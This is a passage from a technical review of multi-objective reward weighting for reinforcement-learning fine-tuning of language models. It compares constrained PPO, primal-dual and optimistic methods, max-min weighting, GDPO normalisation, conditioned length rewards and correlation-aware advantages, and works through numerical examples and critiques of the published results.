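quality = −(a − 4)² − (b − 4)²

so the best point is (4, 4), and both scores start at 0. If training on a leaves b at 0, quality peaks at a = 4, the correct threshold. If b rises half as fast as a, then b is still too low when a reaches 4, and the gain from raising it further outweighs the loss from overshooting on a. Quality then peaks at a = 4.8. If b falls half as fast as a rises, quality peaks at a = 1.6. By symmetry, separate runs on a and b would give a designer the target (4.8, 4.8) in one case and (1.6, 1.6) in the other, although the best point has not moved.

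The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the shift itself. The experiment uses only one pair of rewards and never varies their correlation. The thresholds would also shift if the rewards interacted, for instance if word overlap improved a reply only when its intent was right. The fitted surface is a degree-10 polynomial in two variables, with 66 coefficients estimated from about 200 points, and no single run reached its predicted peak. Still, Moskovitz and colleagues got better results when they trained with the joint thresholds than with the separate ones, which is what a designer needs to know.

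### Multipliers as weights

Their remedy replaces fixed weights with targets. In its simplest form, the policy should stay as close as possible to the reference model while reaching both thresholds:

maximise −KL( π ‖ π_ref ) subject to v₁ ≥ 0.23 and v₂ ≥ 0.48

where v₁ and v₂ are the policy's average METEOR and intent scores. The standard way to solve such a problem is to give each condition a multiplier, μ, and form the Lagrangian:

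L = −KL( π ‖ π_ref ) + μ₁ (v₁ − 0.23) + μ₂ (v₂ − 0.48)

Training alternates between two steps. PPO changes the policy to raise L with the multipliers held fixed. The thresholds are constants in this step, so PPO is maximising an ordinary weighted sum with weights μ₁ and μ₂ and a KL penalty. Then each multiplier moves to lower L:

μⱼ ← max( 0, μⱼ − η (vⱼ − θⱼ) )

Here θⱼ is the threshold and η is the step size. With η = 0.5 and an average intent score of 0.44, the weight on intent rises by 0.02. If the score rises to 0.50, the weight falls by 0.01. This is called primal-dual training because one step changes the policy (the primal variable) and the other changes the multipliers (the dual variables).

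The adjustable KL coefficient in the PPO baseline is already a multiplier of this kind, with a reference KL of 0.5 as its threshold.

A value function for the weighted sum goes out of date whenever the weights change. Moskovitz and colleagues avoid this by training a separate value function for each term and for KL, then combining the advantages with the current weights. They also keep the multipliers within a fixed range and update them with little momentum, so that a weight does not stay high after its score has reached the threshold. Because the value functions are inaccurate early in training, they use actual rewards to check whether the thresholds have been met.

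They compared several versions, each with five seeds. The ranks below are for the evaluation score at the end of training.

| Method | Maximises | Conditions | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the reference model | Each score equals its threshold | First, narrowly |
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the reference model | Each score is at least its threshold | Second |
| All-PPO | The combined scores | Each score is at most its threshold, with a limit on KL | Lower |
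| PPO | A fixed weighted sum | A limit on KL | Lower |
| PPO-SAT | Minus the squared distance of each score from its threshold | Fixed weights on the distances | Lower |

Under μ-PPO, a multiplier cannot fall below zero, so a term that has passed its threshold gets no weight but may keep rising as a side effect of training on the others, as intent did. ξ-PPO allows negative weights, which push the score back down. For intent, a negative weight rewards replies whose category differs from the transcript's, so whether the method is sensible depends on the evaluation score used to set the threshold. In one published sample, a speaker says that New York University has rejected them, and the ξ-PPO model replies, "What did you do?"

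PPO-SAT may have failed for a simpler reason. A single reply's intent score is always 0 or 1, so a squared penalty on its distance from 0.48 is 0.27 for a matching reply and 0.23 for a mismatched one. The paper's pseudocode applies the penalty to individual replies, which would slightly favour mismatches instead of holding the average at 0.48.

The comparison with fixed weights was reasonably fair. Moskovitz and colleagues tried ten weight settings for PPO and kept the best, which gave intent twice the weight of METEOR, and the search for thresholds also took ten runs. When both methods ran three times as long, ξ-PPO maintained its evaluation score better than PPO with fixed weights, although one of the three ξ-PPO runs became unstable after about twice the normal length.

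Setting the thresholds 10% lower made the evaluation score rise faster at first but level off sooner, while setting them 10% higher led to over-optimisation.

### Finding thresholds in one run

Ten preliminary runs take a lot of compute, so Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for the thresholds during training. They used the Nelder–Mead method, which needs only the evaluation score at each point it tries, not gradients. For two reward terms, the method keeps a triangle of three threshold pairs. ξ-PPO trains the policy until it reaches each pair. Nelder–Mead then ranks the pairs by evaluation score and replaces the worst with its reflection through the midpoint of the other two.

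Suppose the pairs (intent, METEOR) are (0.42, 0.20), (0.46, 0.20) and (0.44, 0.22), and the first is worst. The midpoint of the other two is (0.45, 0.21), and reflecting the worst pair through it gives the next pair to test, (0.48, 0.22). If that pair is the best so far, the method tests one further in the same direction. If it is poor, the method tests one closer to the midpoint, and if that also fails, it shrinks the triangle formed by the three pairs towards the best one.

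To guard against impossible targets, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score, the search started near the untrained model's scores and dropped any pair that took more than an eighth of the run. It achieved strong evaluation scores in 256,000 training steps, compared with about 1.4 million for PPO's ten tuning runs and final run combined. It also outperformed PPO with a third of the steps when BLEU was added to the reward as a third term.

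One published run stopped at a local peak, while others found the highest one. Moskovitz and colleagues note that the range of achievable thresholds was small, so the first triangle may already have contained a good pair. The search also needs the evaluation score repeatedly, so with human raters, each corner of the triangle would need a new round of ratings.

### Why the multipliers oscillate

Adjusting weights during training adds another source of instability, because the reward changes while the policy is learning from it. A weight set by a multiplier keeps rising while its score is below the threshold, so it is too high when the score reaches the threshold, and the score overshoots. The weight starts to fall only after the overshoot, and it is too low by the time the score returns to the threshold.

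The simplest model of this has two numbers, x for the policy and y for the multiplier, measured from their correct values. Each step adds αy to x and subtracts αx from y, so the squared distance from the solution, x² + y², grows by a factor of 1 + α². With α = 0.1, the pair spirals away from the solution and is about 1.6 times as far from it after 100 steps as at the start. The average over the whole path can still approach the solution, but standard results for primal-dual training guarantee convergence only for this average, while designers deploy the last policy.

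Moskovitz and colleagues observed these oscillations. They were worst in All-PPO, which maximises the same scores that its conditions limit, and the researchers suggest this is why it performed poorly. The METEOR multiplier in ξ-PPO also oscillated, with long stable periods in between. The researchers warn that averaging curves over several seeds can hide oscillations, because the runs rarely oscillate in step.

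Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, offer a correction. Their optimistic method bases each update on a prediction of where the other variable is going. In its simplest form, it replaces the current gradient gₜ with

2gₜ − gₜ₋₁

which assumes that the gradient will change by the same amount again. If both updates in the two-number model use this rule, the distance from the solution shrinks to about 0.6 of its starting value after 100 steps instead of growing to 1.6.

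Their worked example has two possible replies. The first earns a reward of 1 and a safety score of −0.7, the second earns 0 and 0.3, and the average safety score must be at least zero. The policy can therefore give the first reply at most 30% of the time, which is also how often the reference model gives it. At the correct multiplier, 1, both replies have a total score of 0.3, so the optimal policy matches the reference model. However, small errors in the multiplier change the optimal policy a lot. With β = 0.05, a multiplier of 0.9 raises the optimal probability of the first reply to 0.76, and a multiplier of 1.1 lowers it to 0.05. Ordinary primal-dual training did not converge in this example, but the optimistic version did.

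Li, Ju and Shroff prove that the last policy converges, not just the average, under three assumptions:

- Some policy satisfies every condition with room to spare.
- The rewards are bounded.
- The reference model gives every allowed response at least some fixed positive probability.

With suitable step sizes, the sum of the policy's KL divergence from the optimum and the squared error in the multipliers then has an upper bound that shrinks by a constant factor each step. METEOR and intent satisfy the second assumption, but a fluency term based on raw log-probability would not.

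This result assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution and that updates are exact. For a neural network, the paper proves only that the policy reaches a neighbourhood of the optimum. That proof also assumes that small parameter changes have a limited effect on log-probabilities and that the error in each update is bounded. The size of the neighbourhood depends on that error and on the minimum probability in the third assumption, which is tiny for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, the least likely response has a probability of at most about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. The theorem supports the method's design but is probably a poor guide to the accuracy of a real run.

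They also tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model, with helpfulness as the reward and safety as the condition. The optimistic version met the safety condition with competitive reward, while ordinary primal-dual training ended with worse safety. They deliberately chose large step sizes to make the ordinary method unstable, so the experiment shows that optimism widens the range of workable settings, but not how often the ordinary method fails at moderate step sizes. The implementation seems to apply the prediction only to the multiplier and to train the policy with standard PPO. In the two-number model, correcting only one update this way almost stops the distance from growing but does not shrink it, so in practice some of the damping may have to come from the KL penalty.

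### Raising the lowest score

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models with Fair and Stable Reward Composition in Reinforcement Learning*, a paper at the EMNLP conference, adjust the weights without thresholds. Their method, Fast RL, tries to solve

max over policies of the min over weights of Σ wⱼrⱼ

where the weights are non-negative and add to one. For a given policy, the minimum puts all the weight on the lowest-scoring term, so the method aims to raise the lowest score. With two terms, the lower score equals their mean minus their standard deviation, and the paper proves a more general form of this relation. The objective therefore rewards a high average and penalises imbalance between the terms.

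In practice the weights move gradually, by a rule known as mirror descent. They start equal, and after each batch

wⱼ ← wⱼ · exp(−λrⱼ) / Σₖ wₖ · exp(−λrₖ)

A term with a low score gains weight relative to the others. When terms conflict, the designer can smooth the scores and add a fixed bias in favour of the more important terms.

This rule compares raw scores, so it makes sense only if they are on a common scale. In the dialogue experiments, intent was around 0.45, METEOR around 0.2 and BLEU around 0.003. With λ = 1, BLEU would have 98% of the weight after 20 updates because its values are small for this task. The total reward would then be so small that the KL penalty would dominate, which could make a run look stable by keeping the policy near its starting point. The code in the paper's appendix has the opposite sign, exp(+λrⱼ), so it favours rewards with higher scores and would put 99%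 of the weight on intent. The paper does not make clear which version produced the results.

Those results include a rare test of how the number of reward terms affects stability. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on DailyDialog with two, three and four rewards, using three seeds for each, and tracked an evaluation score similar to the one in the earlier study.

| Rewards | PPO, fixed weights | Constrained method with Nelder–Mead | Fast RL |
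|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR, intent | Stable early on | Stable early on | Stable early on |
| The same plus BLEU | Stable | Unstable | Stable |
| The same plus BLEU and BERTScore | Unstable | Unstable | Stable |

In this experiment, fixed-weight training became less stable only when the fourth reward term was added. BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare the meanings of words, may have caused this through its scale or its conflicts with the other terms. The experiment did not keep the spread of the total reward equal across the three settings. It also defined stability by the evaluation score and did not report KL or gradient norm. Even with Fast RL, quality tended to decline after about 75 epochs.

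The result for the constrained method contradicts Moskovitz and colleagues, who found that it beat PPO with the same three rewards. The Nelder–Mead settings may explain the disagreement. Li, Zhang and colleagues list coefficients of 1 for both expansion and shrinking, where the original used 2 and 0.5. With a coefficient of 1, the expansion step returns the point just tried and the shrinking step leaves the triangle unchanged. If they ran the search this way, they tested a weaker version of it.

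GPT-4 chose Fast RL's reply in 66% of 50 conversations, compared with 22% for the constrained method and 10% for PPO. However, GPT-4 was prompted to choose the "most moderate" response, which is not necessarily the best one.

The gains over fixed weights were smaller on other tasks. On Wu and colleagues' question-answering task, Li, Zhang and colleagues compared Fast RL with the original hand-set weights.

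| Method | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.469 | 0.793 | 0.225 |
| Hand-set weights | 0.518 | 0.823 | 0.226 |
| Fast RL | 0.518 | 0.822 | 0.243 |

Only completeness changed noticeably. In a third experiment, with LLaMA-7B and rewards for helpfulness and safety, 44.9% of responses were safe with Fast RL and 44.3% with fixed weights. These results suggest that max-min weighting can match a hand-tuned sum without a search for weights, but they give little reason to expect a much better model.

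### Following the Pareto front or the gradients

Lu and colleagues, whose argument about non-convex fronts was discussed earlier, propose two further rules. They tested both mainly on Qwen3-8B, an open model, using maths problems and three rewards that are each 0 or 1. Accuracy depends on the final answer. Conciseness depends on how the response's length compares with the average length of earlier responses, so the standard gets stricter as the model learns to write less. Clarity is based on words such as "first" and "second" that mark steps in the reasoning.

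The first rule uses hypervolume, which for two terms is the area of all score pairs that at least one checkpoint so far matches or beats. If the checkpoints have scores (0.8, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.9), measured from (0, 0), this area is 0.64. A new checkpoint at (0.7, 0.8) adds 0.03. After each step, the rule measures the added hypervolume ΔHV on validation problems and multiplies the next step's rewards by

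0.5 + 1.5 · tanh(ΔHV)

This factor is 0.5 when a checkpoint adds nothing and approaches 2 when it adds a great deal.

The factor multiplies the whole sum, so the ratios between the weights do not change, although Lu and colleagues call this dynamic weighting. It acts more like a learning rate that rises after progress. Under standard GRPO it should have no effect, because group normalisation divides it out. Yet in the accuracy-focused GRPO runs, with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the hypervolume rule had an accuracy of 0.850 with 619 tokens per response, compared with 0.832 and 701 for fixed weights. If those runs divided by the standard deviation, as is usual, this gap shows how much two equivalent runs can differ by chance.

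The other two algorithms, REINFORCE and RLOO, do not divide by the standard deviation in their standard forms, so the factor can matter there. REINFORCE is the basic policy gradient, and RLOO uses the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt as its baseline. The hypervolume rule beat fixed weights on all three measures in four of the nine comparisons, which covered all three algorithms with three sets of weights each. With REINFORCE and equal weights, the factor was larger on average but the results were worse, which Lu and colleagues attribute to overly aggressive updates.

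Their second rule does change the balance between terms. It computes the gradient of each term separately and measures its agreement with the sum of all the gradients:

Iⱼ = ∇Jⱼ · Σₖ ∇Jₖ

The weights then change by

wⱼ ← wⱼ · exp(ηIⱼ/μ), rescaled to add to one

where η is the learning rate and μ limits how far the weights move. The derivation considers a small step along the weighted gradient. To first order, this step raises the unweighted total of all the objectives by an amount proportional to Σ wⱼIⱼ, so shifting weight towards terms with a large Iⱼ speeds up the total's improvement.

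Suppose two terms have gradients (2, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6). Their sum is (1.2, 0.6), so I₁ = 2.4 and I₂ = −0.6, and the second term loses weight. The rule therefore gives more weight to terms with large gradients that agree with the rest, and can neglect a weak term that conflicts with them. Fast RL would give the second term more weight if its score were lower, and Lagrange multipliers would do so if its score were below its threshold.

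Lu and colleagues prove that the ratio between any two weights stays bounded if the step sizes shrink fast enough for their sum to converge. The weights also converge under this condition, so the later part of the run resembles training with fixed weights. In the experiments, the weight on conciseness soon fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. This shift is consistent with the KL divergence between models trained on single objectives. The accuracy and clarity models stayed close to each other, while the conciseness model moved away from both.

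The table compares the gradient-based rule with one set of fixed weights, 0.25 for accuracy and 0.375 for each of the other two objectives. The last column shows results for the same fixed weights in the hypervolume experiment, which used a constant learning rate instead of a decaying one. Each cell gives accuracy, tokens per response and clarity, averaged over the checkpoints on the Pareto front.

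| Algorithm | Gradient-based weights | Fixed weights, decaying rate | Fixed weights, constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.836 / 650 / 0.980 | 0.835 / 842 / 0.950 | 0.837 / 650 / 0.970 |
| REINFORCE | 0.802 / 1202 / 0.868 | 0.755 / 1361 / 0.825 | 0.778 / 676 / 0.985 |
| RLOO | 0.820 / 701 / 0.980 | 0.830 / 824 / 0.940 | 0.830 / 565 / 0.967 |

With a decaying learning rate, the gradient-based rule clearly does better under GRPO and REINFORCE. With a constant rate, fixed weights match it almost exactly under GRPO and produce much shorter responses under the other two algorithms. Much of the measured advantage may come from how the learning rate affects the baseline. Lu and colleagues also compared all the methods at the same constant rate, on maths and database-query tasks, and report that the gradient-based rule had the best trade-offs overall. It reached its Pareto fronts in about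 6 fewer steps on average, out of roughly 70.

In these runs, Lu and colleagues left the KL penalty out of the reward and effectively disabled clipping. Both are usual safeguards, but they interfere with treating the total gradient as a weighted sum of separate gradients. Lu and colleagues found that disabling clipping improved the results, but they don't report gradient norms or KL from the reference model during these runs.

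The method helped less when the objectives conflicted strongly. With Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shorter responses were consistently less accurate, and both rules brought only limited gains.

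## Correctness with format or length, and how rewards are normalised before summing

Models that solve maths or coding problems usually train on scores that a program can check. One term might be 1 when the final answer is right, and another might be 1 when the response follows a required layout or stays within a length limit. In *GDPO*, a study from NVIDIA, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) concluded that GRPO should not add such rewards before normalising. Their alternative, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, normalises each term before summing.

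### The order of adding and normalising

Suppose a policy writes two responses to a prompt, and each response can earn two rewards of 0 or 1, for a total of 0, 1 or 2. If the two totals differ by d, each lies d/2 from their mean and the sample standard deviation is d/√2, so GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 for any nonzero d. A response that earns both rewards when the other earns neither therefore gets the same advantage as one that is ahead by a single reward. Liu and colleagues call this a collapse of the advantages.

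GDPO has three steps:

1. Within each group, normalise every term separately: Aᵢₖ = (rᵢₖ − mean of term k) / (standard deviation of term k).
2. Add the results with the stated weights: Aᵢ = Σ wₖAᵢₖ.
3. Subtract the mean of Aᵢ over the whole batch and divide by its standard deviation over the batch.

The normalised scores already average zero within each group, so the last step only divides every advantage in the batch by the same number. This stops the advantages from growing as the designer adds terms and preserves the differences between groups. Without this step, some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge.

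The table gives the advantages for two responses with equal weights, leaving out GDPO's batch step.

| Totals | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1, 1 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 1 and 1, from different terms | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Removing the division, as Dr. GRPO does, also gives a response that leads by two rewards a larger advantage than one that leads by one. Liu and colleagues object that this helps only a little. As the number of responses or terms grows, GDPO produces many more distinct advantages than GRPO does with or without the division.

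Contrary to one of their examples, GDPO with equal weights cannot separate three responses that all have a total of 1, such as scores of (1, 1, 0) on one term and (0, 0, 1) on the other. Because each response's two scores sum to 1, the normalised scores are exact opposites and add to zero.

More distinct advantages also help only if the designer wants those distinctions. Suppose four responses score (1, 0, 0, 0) for correctness and (0, 1, 1, 0) for format. With equal weights, GRPO gives each of the first three responses an advantage of 0.5. GDPO gives 0.63 to the correct response and 0.37 to each of the two well-formatted ones, because correctness is the rarer success in this group. The designer may prefer this, but it departs from the equal weights they set. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) shows that, if one treats the standard deviations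 as fixed, GDPO follows an objective that weights term k by wₖ/σₖ on each prompt, where σₖ is the term's standard deviation in that group.

A term that hardly varies therefore gets a large weight. This is why GDPO, like GRPO, magnified the negligible fluency difference in the earlier four-reply example.

### Tool calls

Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on tool calling, in which a model answers a request by naming a function and filling in its arguments. They trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, sampling four responses to each. The format reward was 0 or 1. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, depending on how many function names, argument names and argument values matched the reference. The table gives percentages on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, averaged over five training runs.

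| Training | Accuracy, 1.5B | Correct format, 1.5B | Accuracy, 3B | Correct format, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 4.7 | 31.9 | 58.4 |
| GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 | 39.2 | 81.6 |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3 | 0 | – | – |
| GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 | 40.9 | 82.2 |

GDPO improved both measures at both sizes, although its runs varied more in how soon they learned the format.

Without division by the standard deviation, the 1.5B model never learned the format. The different ranges of the two rewards may explain why. Suppose one response in a group of four scores 3 for correctness while the others score −3, and all four have the same format. Without the division, the correct response has an advantage of 4.5. If only format varies, and one response in four gets it right, that response has an advantage of 0.75. Correctness therefore has six times the influence. With the division, both advantages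 are 1.5, so the policy can learn the format from groups in which only format varies.

The same property was harmful in the ALFWorld experiments described earlier, where it let a small bonus dominate whenever every attempt failed. The division helps only when the minor term is worth learning.

In the run behind the 0% result, the correctness reward rose as high as it did under GDPO, while the format reward stayed flat. Liu and colleagues describe the result as a sign of instability, but failing to improve one reward is a different problem from erratic updates.

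### Mathematics under a length limit

For mathematics, the two rewards were 1 for a correct answer and 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps on 40,000 competition problems, with 16 responses per problem.

On DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, the smallest of the three, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both methods, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered under both, but faster under GDPO. After about 400 steps, correctness began to decline under GRPO, and the longest response in each batch grew sharply. Under GDPO, correctness kept rising and the longest response kept getting shorter.

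The arithmetic explains the difference in length. For example, a group of 16 responses might include 8 correct ones, one of which is too long.

| Response | Number | GRPO | GDPO before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, within the limit | 7 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| Wrong, within the limit | 8 | −0.85 | −0.72 |
| Correct, too long | 1 | −0.85 | −2.78 |

GDPO discourages the overlong response more than three times as strongly because violations are rare in this group. It still discourages overlong responses when almost every response meets the limit.

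The decline in correctness is harder to explain. In a group where every response is within the limit, the length term is constant, so GRPO and GDPO rank the responses by correctness alone and their advantages differ only by the batch factor. By step 400, most groups were like this. The divergence must have come from the few groups with an overlong response, from the batch factor, or from chance. The tool-calling curves show the median and spread of five runs, but the mathematics curves do not, so chance is difficult to rule out.

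Liu and colleagues base their claim that GDPO is more stable on reward curves and response lengths. These can show that a run deteriorated, but only step KL or gradient norm would show whether unusually large updates caused it.

The next table shows results on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, followed by the percentage of responses over 4,000 tokens.

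| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 / 91.5 | 23.1 / 10.8 | 29.4 / 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 / 85.6 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 / 71.3 | 54.6 / 2.5 | 56.9 / 0.1 |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for all three models, but every trained model was less accurate than before training. The length term had lowered accuracy somewhat on hard problems, and GDPO reduced this loss without eliminating it. Across all five benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten comparisons, less accurate in four and equal in one.

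### Why a smaller weight changed little

One way to try to recover the lost accuracy is to lower the weight on length. Liu and colleagues did this with the 7B model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1 and setting the weight on length to 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. On AIME, cutting it to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong responses by at most 0.4 percentage points under GRPO and 1.3 under GDPO, and did not always raise it. The share clearly rose under both methods only at 0.25.

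They attribute this to the difference in difficulty. A model can meet a length limit by stopping sooner, but it has to reason better to raise its accuracy, so it learns to meet the limit early in the run. Once every response in a group meets the limit, the length term has no effect on the group's advantages, whatever its weight.

The sum itself offers another explanation. Suppose that on a given problem the policy is right with probability p_long if it writes a long answer and p_short if it stays within the limit. A long answer earns p_long on average, and a short one earns p_short + w, where w is the weight on length. The short answer is better whenever

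w > p_long − p_short

If keeping to the limit lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points, the policy should write short answers at any weight w above 0.2. Lowering w from 1 to 0.5 affects only problems on which the limit lowers accuracy by more than 50 points, of which there may be very few.

Under GRPO, the weight on length also cancels when all the answers to a hard problem are wrong, as the weight on the ALFWorld bonus did. GDPO keeps the weight by applying it after normalising the group. But GDPO was about as insensitive to the weight as GRPO, which suggests that the cancellation was not the main reason for GRPO's insensitivity.

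### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

Liu and colleagues then changed the length term so that it pays 1 only if the response is both within the limit and correct. This is a conditioned reward. In general, the designer pays term k only when a more important term has reached a threshold t:

r̃ₖ = rₖ if r_main ≥ t, otherwise 0

A short answer now earns p_short(1 + w) on average, and a long one still earns p_long, so the short answer is better only when

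w > (p_long − p_short) / p_short

The table applies both rules to four invented problems.

| Accuracy, long answer | Accuracy, short answer | Short is better if w exceeds (plain term) | Short is better if w exceeds (conditioned term) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 2.00 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | never |

With the plain term, the policy should shorten all four answers at weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.5, but only the third at 0.25. With the conditioned term, it should keep the long answers to the two hardest problems even at a weight of 1, because a short wrong answer gets no reward.

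With the weight on length set to 1, the 7B model's correctness on AIME dipped only slightly at the start of training before recovering.

| Training | Correct, % | Over the limit, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GRPO, plain length term | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GDPO, plain length term | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| GRPO, conditioned length term | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| GDPO, conditioned length term | 57.7 | 12.3 |

GDPO with the conditioned term was more accurate than the original model and exceeded the limit far less often. GRPO with the same reward exceeded the limit more than twice as often as GDPO and still scored 4.4 points lower. The 2024 examination has only 30 problems, so a few of them could account for much of this difference, but GDPO also scored 0.2 to 3 points higher on the other four benchmarks.

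The weights worked as intended once the length term was conditioned. Reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong responses under both methods.

A condition adds a jump to the reward. With weights of 1, a single wrong digit in a short answer lowers the total from 2 to 1 with the plain terms, and from 2 to 0 with the conditioned term. If the main score is continuous and noisy, such as a relevance rating with a threshold of 0.5, two nearly identical responses rated 0.49 and 0.51 can receive very different rewards. The average reward still changes smoothly with the model's parameters, because the probabilities of the responses do, but the jump adds noise to gradients estimated from samples. Any such noise did no visible harm in Liu and colleagues' runs.

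Ye and colleagues, who train models at Apple to write image captions, accept a similar jump in reward for a different reason. They reward good writing only if the ratio of the caption's length to a reference caption's length falls within a set range. They argue that a penalty growing steadily with the difference in length would pull captions towards the reference length too early and limit exploration.

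For code, Liu and colleagues also combined a conditioned length term with the share of tests that a program passes. Adding a third term, for programs that run without errors, reduced the error rate on all four benchmarks under both GRPO and GDPO. Under GDPO, the error rate on CodeContests fell from 13.2% to 2.5%, but pass rates also fell on all four benchmarks, by 0.2 to 3.3 points. GDPO had higher pass rates than GRPO on every benchmark with two terms, but about the same pass rates with three.

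### Comparisons by other groups

Several later papers propose improvements on GDPO and use both GRPO and GDPO as baselines. They include work by Olaleye and colleagues, Hu and colleagues (CorrGRPO), Wang and colleagues (saturation-aware reweighting), and He, Bi and colleagues (*SAW*, 2026). None of these researchers set out to promote either baseline, so their results are a useful check. The table gives percentage accuracy or, for code, the percentage of problems solved.

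| Study | Task and model | Terms | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olaleye and colleagues | Tool calls, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 47.9 | 47.4 |
| Olaleye and colleagues | The same | 3 | 39.7 | 44.6 |
| Olaleye and colleagues | The same | 4 | 51.9 | 51.6 |
| He and colleagues | Tool calls, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 32.6 | 33.8 |
| He and colleagues | Tool calls, Qwen2.5-3B | 2 | 36.3 | 35.6 |
| Hu and colleagues | Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 7 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
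| Hu and colleagues | Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7 | 47.3 | 48.9 |
| Wang and colleagues | Mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 2 | 33.2 | 42.6 |

GDPO was much better in the mathematics experiment, but most of the other differences are small, and two noticeably favour GRPO. He and colleagues used the same training data and rewards as Liu and colleagues but a newer version of the benchmark, and found a smaller gain at 1.5 billion parameters and a loss at 3 billion.

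Olaleye and colleagues trained the same model with two, three and four reward terms. Adding a length term to correctness and format made GRPO's results much less repeatable, raising the standard deviation of its accuracy over seven seeds from 0.6 to 7.6 points. GDPO's standard deviation rose only from 0.8 to 1.2. The number of terms does not seem to be the cause, because the two GRPO runs with a recorded accuracy for four terms scored 52.1% and 51.7%. These runs had no reference penalty and only one update per batch, so neither the penalty nor clipping limited the changes to the policy.

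GDPO also achieved about 7% more training reward than GRPO with three terms and about 13% more with four. The gain with four terms did not improve accuracy on new requests.

### When the terms are correlated

CorrGRPO keeps GRPO's numerator and replaces the covariances in its denominator with correlations:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / √( Σⱼ Σₖ ρⱼₖ )

where ρⱼₖ is the correlation between terms j and k within the group. With n uncorrelated terms the denominator is √n, and with n perfectly correlated terms it is n. The scales of the terms, to which Hu and colleagues objected, no longer affect the denominator.

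Within a group, CorrGRPO's advantages are proportional to GRPO's because each method divides the same differences by a single number. CorrGRPO therefore cannot stop a large-scale term from dominating the ranking of the responses, and can only change how much one prompt counts relative to another. In the four-reply example this is enough, because the correlations add up to 1 and the largest advantage is 0.0075 instead of 1.5.

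The correlations have no units, so multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the advantages by ten, as in Dr. GRPO. The formula can also make the advantages too large when terms are strongly negatively correlated. If two terms have standard deviations of 1 and 0.5 and a correlation of −0.99, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.51, but the denominator is 0.14. The advantages then have a standard deviation of 3.6, compared with 1 under GRPO.

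Hu and colleagues mainly tested CorrGRPO on code generation, with rewards for layout, valid syntax, compiling, running, passing every test, similarity to a reference program and speed. Several of these rewards rise together because a program has to compile before it can run, and run before it can pass. Averaged over four benchmarks, CorrGRPO solved more problems than GRPO and GDPO at all four model sizes, by 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points over GRPO and 1.0 to 2.6 over GDPO. The largest gain was on the 228 test problems from the training dataset, where the 7B model solved 24.1% after training with CorrGRPO and 15.8% with GRPO. However, fewer of the CorrGRPO model's programs ran without errors (80.7%, compared with 85.5% for GRPO).

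For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, CorrGRPO raised the share of completely correct tool calls from 63.4% under GRPO to 67.6%. The coding comparison lacks a run of GRPO without division by the standard deviation, so some of the benefit there may come from removing that division rather than from using the correlations.

Olaleye and colleagues change the weights themselves. Their argument is that if format and correctness rise and fall together, a weighted sum counts their shared variation twice. They normalise each term over the batch, giving a vector z of scores for each response, and then compute

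A = w · Σ^(−1/2) z

and normalise the result over the batch again. Here w contains the stated weights and Σ is the matrix of correlations between the terms. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2), known as whitening, turns the scores into uncorrelated components that stay as close as possible to the original terms.

For two terms with stated weights a and b and correlation ρ, this is the same as using the weights

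v₁ = (a + b) / (2√(1 + ρ)) + (a − b) / (2√(1 − ρ))

v₂ = (a + b) / (2√(1 + ρ)) − (a − b) / (2√(1 − ρ))

When ρ = 0, these weights are a and b. If a is larger than b, the second weight becomes negative once ρ exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²), which is about 0.55 for a = 1 and b = 0.3. With the same a and b and a correlation of 0.98, the weights are 2.94 and −2.01, so training pushes the policy to lower the second score.

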